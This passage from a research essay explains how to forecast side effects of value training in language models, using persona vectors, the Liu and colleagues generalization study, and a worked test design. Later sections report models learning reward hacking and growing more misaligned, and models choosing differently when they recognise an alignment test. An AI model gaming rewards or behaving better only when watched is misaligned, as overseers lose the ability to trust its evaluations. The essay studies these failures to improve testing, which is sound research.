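3. Ask a judge model to score the responses, and keep only those that make sense and show the intended behavior.
4. Record the model's activations at one layer while it writes each remaining response, and average them over the response.
5. Average the results for each prompt, and subtract the second average from the first.

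If h⁺ is the average activation for responses that show the trait and h⁻ is the average for responses that oppose it, the persona vector is

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two. If they average (3, 1) for cruel responses and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the persona vector for cruelty is the difference, (2, −1). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should make its answers crueler.

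Researchers compare two persona vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the vector for rudeness is (1, −1), its similarity to the cruelty vector is 3 / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95. A forecaster might then expect that training a model to be rude would also make it crueler.

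Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining. These early vectors could still change the finished assistant's behavior, although their directions continued to shift. This is encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that vectors measured before further training will remain informative afterward.

### A forecast based on activations

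In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarities like these can predict how training on one value affects other values, an effect they call "alignment generalization".

Liu and colleagues took their values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. An earlier study had divided it into 211 specific behaviors. They kept those that a model could clearly follow or violate in a single conversation, then removed duplicates and a few unsuitable ones. This left 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding, and being considerate toward people outside the conversation. These are narrower than what most people mean by "values", and some are closer to habits of style.

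For each value, the researchers trained separate copies of four base models (Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B-A3B) in two ways. In preference training, a copy learned from 4,000 pairs of responses to prefer the one in each pair that followed the value. In supervised finetuning, a copy learned to imitate 5,000 responses that followed the value. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough data for preference training, so the main analysis measured how training on each of the 49 affected all 66.

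To measure the effects, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions. In one, a user worried about frost demands a yes or no on whether to prune some roses. A confident answer would satisfy the user but might hide uncertainty. A judge model scored how closely each response followed each value, and the average across scenarios gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for each value.

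Suppose a model's score for value v₂ is a before training on value v₁ and a′ afterward. The generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

For example, suppose a model scores 0.6 on admitting uncertainty. If training it to avoid padding raises this score to 0.7, the gain is a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so G = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, so G = −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

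Preference training on one value had large side effects on Qwen-3-8B's other values. The average score for the trained value was 0.33, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. In the worst case, the score was −0.79, which means that training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

### Five ways to predict the side effects

Liu and colleagues used five methods to represent each value as a list of numbers. Two of the methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

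| Method | What represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | The embedding of its written description |
| Behavior embedding | The average difference between the embeddings of responses that follow it and responses that violate it |
| Weight steering | The difference between the weights of a copy trained to follow it and a copy trained to violate it |
| Persona vector | The average difference between the model's activations for responses that follow it and responses that violate it |
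| Gradient | The direction in which training on it would initially push the model's activations |

None of these methods needs the data from the main training or the test scenarios. For each method, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of values, then used a rank correlation to check whether more similar pairs had higher generalization scores.

The descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05, while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. Behavior embeddings were in between, although they used the same embedding model as the descriptions. Knowing what a model does when it follows a value therefore seems to help much more than knowing how people describe the value.

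No method of this kind could reach 1, because similarity is symmetric and can't capture side effects that differ by direction. Training on honesty might make a model less tactful, for instance, even if training on tact doesn't make it less honest. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling for symmetric methods at about 0.89. Coherence graphs also have symmetric links, so they face the same kind of limit, but the limit is high enough that symmetry isn't the main obstacle.

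A correlation of 0.45 is useful, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. When data from another model are available, a forecaster might do better by simply expecting similar side effects in the next model. The side effects in one model resembled those in the others, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between models that had the same kind of training, and 0.58 to 0.69 between preference training and supervised finetuning. Part of this similarity probably comes from using the same training examples for every model. Unlike persona vectors, this method also can't predict the effects of a value that nobody has tested.

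Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, and defined a set's coherence as the average similarity of its members. They then inserted a response that violated one of the values into a conversation and checked whether the model went back to following that value. Models trained on more coherent sets did so more often, with a correlation of 0.43 when the researchers measured coherence with persona vectors. When they used descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and could have been due to chance. Thagard's theory also suggests that values which fit together are harder to dislodge, though "coherence" in this study means similarity, not explanation or support.

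### The challenge to graphs built from statements

These results are a problem for AGM and the coherence models, which represent values as sentences. If descriptions of values are almost useless for predicting how those values interact in training, links that someone has judged from the wording may be just as unhelpful. For example, a graph built from such links could miss the connection between creativity and harmful requests.

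One reply is that similarity between two descriptions doesn't show whether the values support each other or conflict. "Boiling shrimp alive is wrong" and "boiling shrimp alive is acceptable" would probably have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words, but a person or model rating links for a coherence graph would mark them as conflicting. The five methods didn't include ratings of support and conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether such ratings would predict the generalization scores. Researchers could test this without new training by having a model rate every pair of the 66 values and comparing the ratings with the scores.

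The success of the behavior embeddings suggests a way to improve the ratings. A forecaster could have the cooking assistant answer the same requests while following one value and then the other, and measure how often its answers agree, instead of asking whether two sentences fit together. This could identify values that sound unrelated but lead to the same recipes.

Another reply is that Liu and colleagues trained values directly, while the cooking assistant's values change because of a new concept and a new belief. In the cheese and consciousness experiments, which changed beliefs, the new values followed fairly naturally from what the models had learned. A graph might therefore predict how a belief affects a value even if it can't predict how training on one value affects another.

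New concepts could also make persona vectors outdated. A persona vector is computed from examples the model writes of following and violating a value, using the concepts it already has. The cooking assistant's vector for V1 (causing needless pain is wrong) would initially come from responses about people, dogs and perhaps chickens. Once the assistant learns the concept "sentient animal", following V1 may also mean protecting shrimp, and the vector could change. A forecast based on the old vector would miss the change the forecaster wants to predict.

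The two approaches may work best for different parts of the same forecast. Developers could use a graph to estimate whether learning that shrimp may feel pain will lead the assistant to oppose boiling them alive. If they then train it to refuse such recipes, persona vectors could help them predict whether it will also start lecturing users about their other meals.

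## Testing a forecast on a trained model

The procedure described here combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole. Researchers record a model's choices, write down several rival forecasts, teach the model a new concept, record its choices again and score the forecasts.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each combination, a forecaster estimated in advance how likely the training was to make the failure more common. Their best method ranked a case where the failure became more common above one where it didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading language models that simply read the data and gave a probability scored 48 to 65%. None of these methods used a model of belief revision,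 and they forecast only increases in failures, but researchers can borrow much of the design.

### Recording the model's choices

The first measurement uses scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Twelve values make 66 pairs, so writing 20 scenarios per pair, as Liu and colleagues did, gives 1,320. For the cooking assistant, some scenarios should involve shrimp and others only familiar animals, because the five possible outcomes differ in where the choices change.

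| Outcome | Choices that would show it |
|---|---|
| V1 (causing needless pain is wrong) carries over | The assistant protects shrimp from pain as it already protects dogs |
| V1 splits | It now treats felt suffering and bodily reactions differently |
| V1 is absorbed | It follows a broader value when that value conflicts with V1 |
| V2 (boiling shrimp alive is acceptable) is dropped | It stops recommending live boiling |
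| V2 stays and H1 (shrimp may feel pain) is rejected | It keeps the recipe and denies that shrimp feel pain |

An assistant's answers about what it values are a poor guide to its choices, although asking would be easier than testing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models reported and those they followed in scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. Self-reports can also be out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers finetuned models to predict their own behavior, and one model's predictions partly described its behavior before the training. Researchers should still record stated values, because a gap between those values and the assistant's choices can reveal a failed test.

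Researchers should allow neutral answers when models compare values in the abstract, but force a choice in concrete scenarios. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons made them better predictors of the models' choices. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models kept answering "depends", and the relationship between comparisons and choices disappeared or even reversed. Researchers should repeat each scenario several times so that indifference shows up as an even split. They should also vary the style of the options, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did, so that a preference for formality isn't mistaken for compassion.

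Some apparent changes will be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan also trained models on known proportions of harmful advice to find how small a change the instrument's questions could detect. In a preliminary run, two of seven traits shifted clearly but the overall score for all seven didn't move, so it is better to report each value separately.

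Kaplan's results are also a reason to test a reasoning model with its reasoning both on and off. One model was trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, but behaved like a model trained on correct advice as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in training grew.

### Writing down the forecasts

Before training starts, a different model should write the list of statements and decide which pairs might be linked, without seeing any results. The tested model should still rate the links itself, also before training. Researchers could have the other model rate them too, and see which model's ratings produce the better forecast.

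Each method then makes a forecast from the same record. The forecasts below are for the cooking assistant and use the invented numbers from earlier.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AGM | The assistant accepts H1, keeps V1 and drops V2, if V1 is more entrenched |
| Coherence | The same if V2's prior strength is below 0.6; above that, it rejects H1 and keeps V2 |
| Reflective equilibrium | It drops V2 if simplicity has enough weight, and otherwise keeps it |
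| Translation | V1 applies to shrimp, but with less force than to animals that certainly suffer |
| "Nothing changes" | It goes on recommending live boiling |
| Activation similarity | The values closest to the new documents in the model's activations change most |

The reflective equilibrium forecast applies to the version of the assistant that starts with separate verdicts on chickens, lobsters and shrimp. The AGM and coherence models often make the same forecast, so researchers should include values on which their forecasts differ, such as a strongly held V2. Otherwise the test can't show which of the two models predicts better.

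The last two rows are baselines. Activation similarity needs adapting, because Liu and colleagues compared the persona vectors of two values, and a new concept isn't a value. One option is to average the model's activations over the concept documents, subtract the average for unrelated documents, and compare the difference with each value's persona vector. A related method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that an unintended behavior would reach a rate of 23.2% after training, but the actual rate was 63.4%. Methods based on keywords and meaning predicted no change. This suggests using activations to predict which values will change but not by how much.

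Every method should give a probability for each outcome, and researchers should fix these probabilities before training. For a coherence network, the probabilities can come from varying the uncertain weights, as in the earlier example. Researchers can then use past cases to correct the probabilities if they are overconfident. A method can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave a leading language model the same four measurements as their best method, the model ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

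### Teaching the concept

A real concept like sentience is not new to existing models, because their training data already includes the word "sentient" and arguments about whether it applies to shrimp. Researchers could instead invent a concept, such as a new kind of nerve signal in an imaginary shellfish. But a forecast that works for an invented concept may not work for one that many other beliefs depend on. It seems sensible to start with invented concepts and then try real ones.

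The documents should explain the concept and the evidence for it without mentioning recipes or what anyone ought to do. Control documents should teach an equally new concept that is irrelevant to the values, such as a classification of the same shellfish by how their shells reflect light. The control documents should match the main documents in number, length, style and how often they mention shellfish. If both sets make the assistant more reluctant to boil shellfish, the cause is probably the attention to shellfish rather than the concept.

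Some copies should get the documents in a prompt and others through training, with controls for both. Prompting takes little compute and doesn't change the model's weights. However, when the original model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. A prompted change may therefore be closer to following instructions than to revising a value. Synthetic document finetuning makes the change last between conversations, but can do more damage. The two versions need separate scores, since a method could work for only one of them.

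Researchers also have to choose between training the documents into a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a post-trained one, which has also learned to act as an assistant. Base models have less consistent values to measure, but training a post-trained model directly can disrupt what it has learned. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, offer a compromise called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add this to the post-trained model's weights:

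θ_grafted = θ_post-trained + Δ

Training Qwen3-14B directly on documents that included invented companies made it give the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% in the original model. Grafting implanted the intended beliefs just as strongly but raised this figure to only 18%. However, the trained behavior can be weaker after grafting. In Llama-3.3-70B, the behavior scored 43 out of 100 after grafting, compared with 75 after direct training and 27 without training. A researcher who used only grafting might conclude that a value had survived when the training had been too weak to change it.

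One training run isn't enough to test a forecast. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports experiments on a different kind of value change, in which four copies of a model given the same treatment had misalignment scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.55. Jose and Stastny used four or five runs per condition and treated each run, not each answer, as one observation. Several runs also let us judge a forecast stated as a probability. If V2 disappears in three runs out of five, a forecast of 60% was better than a confident forecast either way.

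### Scoring the forecasts

After the training, researchers repeat the scenarios and decide which values have changed. Chen and colleagues counted a failure as more common only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless training data. The same rule would work here if the control documents set the threshold and decreases counted as well as increases.

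Suppose 3 of the 12 values change. The "nothing changes" forecast is right about the other 9. A coherence forecast predicts 5 changes, of which 2 happen and 3 are false alarms.

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence predicted a change | 2 | 3 |
| Coherence predicted no change | 1 | 6 |

The coherence forecast is right about 8 values (2 that changed and 6 that did not), so it is less accurate than the forecast that nothing changes, but it is more informative. Its precision, the share of predicted changes that happened, is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Its recall, the share of actual changes that it predicted, is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The no-change forecast has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never predicts a change. A developer who could check only five values would find two of the three changes by checking the five values predicted to change under the coherence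 forecast, while the no-change forecast would give no guidance on which values to check.

Accuracy is misleading here because it counts all correct answers equally, and most of them are easy. In Chen and colleagues' test cases, only about 22% of failures became more common, so always predicting no increase would have been right about 78% of the time. They therefore also scored the forecasters on a set with equal numbers of changes and non-changes. In the 12-value example, averaging the success rates for changed and unchanged values has the same effect. Coherence then scores (2/3 + 6/9) / 2 = 67%, and "nothing changes" scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 50%.

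Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, Finley claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right about 98% of the time. Finley's forecasts still contained information, and *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, rates them 36% better than random chance.

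Probabilities allow a finer comparison using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a change, 0 for none). Lower is better. If the coherence forecast gives a 50% chance of change to each of the five values it predicts will change and 10% to the rest, its Brier score is 0.18. "Nothing changes", a probability of zero for every value, scores 0.25. But giving every value a 25% chance would score 0.19, almost as good as the coherence forecast.

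Twelve values are also too few to rule out luck. Someone who picked five of them at random would catch at least two of the three changes 36% of the time. With 60 values and the same proportions, random picks would do as well only about 2.5% of the time. That figure would be higher if related values change together, as the coherence models predict, because 60 related values provide less evidence than 60 independent ones. Researchers would do better to test several unrelated concepts than to add more values to one test.

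### How the test can fail

If researchers tune a network's weights after seeing the results, the forecast will fit the values they used and do much worse on new ones. Schank and Ranney, for example, improved ECHO's match with people's rankings by adjusting the network after seeing those rankings. Chen and colleagues avoided this by setting their weights on one group of cases and testing them on new datasets and stronger models. Kaplan used a preliminary run to choose which traits to study, then wrote new questions for the main experiment.

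A graph builder may already know the likely answer. When Thagard wrote ECHO's input, he knew that the oxygen theory had won, and a language model that has read about animal welfare will know how people often respond to evidence of pain. One way to detect this is to replace "shrimp", "pain" and "boiling" with invented words and keep the stated relations between them. If the forecast gets much worse, the builder was probably relying on memory. Huntsman and Thomas's generated statements about rooms provide another check, because the right links follow from the statements and there is no famous outcome to remember.

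A model trained on documents may repeat their claims without acting on them. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a high score, as a harmless way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Jose and Stastny hoped this belief would prevent the broader misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat, but after further training taught it to cheat, the model became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A separate set of documents linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, and that link affected the model's later moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

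If the cooking assistant failed in this way, it would answer questions about shrimp pain correctly but its recipes wouldn't change. A coherence forecast can predict the same pattern if V1 is weak, so researchers need to check whether the assistant uses the belief in other tasks, such as designing a shrimp tank. They shouldn't fix the problem by training the model to pass those checks. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using false facts without mentioning the prompt, and they acknowledge that this made their measure of belief harder to trust.

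A model may choose differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war in 32 scenarios. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered their average willingness from 21 to 7 out of 100. It also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence but in only 8 with it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect in the other 12. Researchers therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount. Recognition may also make a model behave worse, because it detects that its actions have no real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

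Comparing choices before and after training partly solves this problem, but only if the model is equally likely to recognize the test both times. An assistant that has just trained on thousands of documents about shrimp pain might be more likely to suspect that a question about shrimp is a test. Researchers could check for this by running the scenarios with and without a sentence that announces a test. If the sentence changes the model's choices more after training than before, recognition may explain part of the apparent value change.

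General damage from training is the easiest failure to mistake for a change in values. Suppose V1 wins 90% of its conflicts before training and 60% afterward, while another value rises from 10% to 40%. It looks as if one value has weakened and the other has grown, but the model may just be choosing more randomly. Nutter and colleagues use a measure called decisiveness that helps to distinguish these cases. If P is the probability that a model prefers one option to another, its decisiveness for that pair is

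|2P − 1|

Here decisiveness falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for both values, which suggests damage. If V2 instead went from winning 90% of its conflicts to winning 10%, decisiveness would stay at 0.8, and the model would have reversed a clear preference. In Qwen3-14B, direct training on synthetic documents lowered average decisiveness from 0.65 to 0.33, and grafting lowered it to 0.45.

Damage can also show up as contradictions or lost skills. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI nearly always took the same position when researchers repeated a question, while narrowly finetuned models contradicted themselves more. The two most inconsistent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. If a damaged model gives unusable answers to some questions, dropping those answers can create a false change, because the scores before and after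 then cover different questions. To check for this, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recalculated its results using only questions with usable answers both times, and found almost exactly the same pattern.
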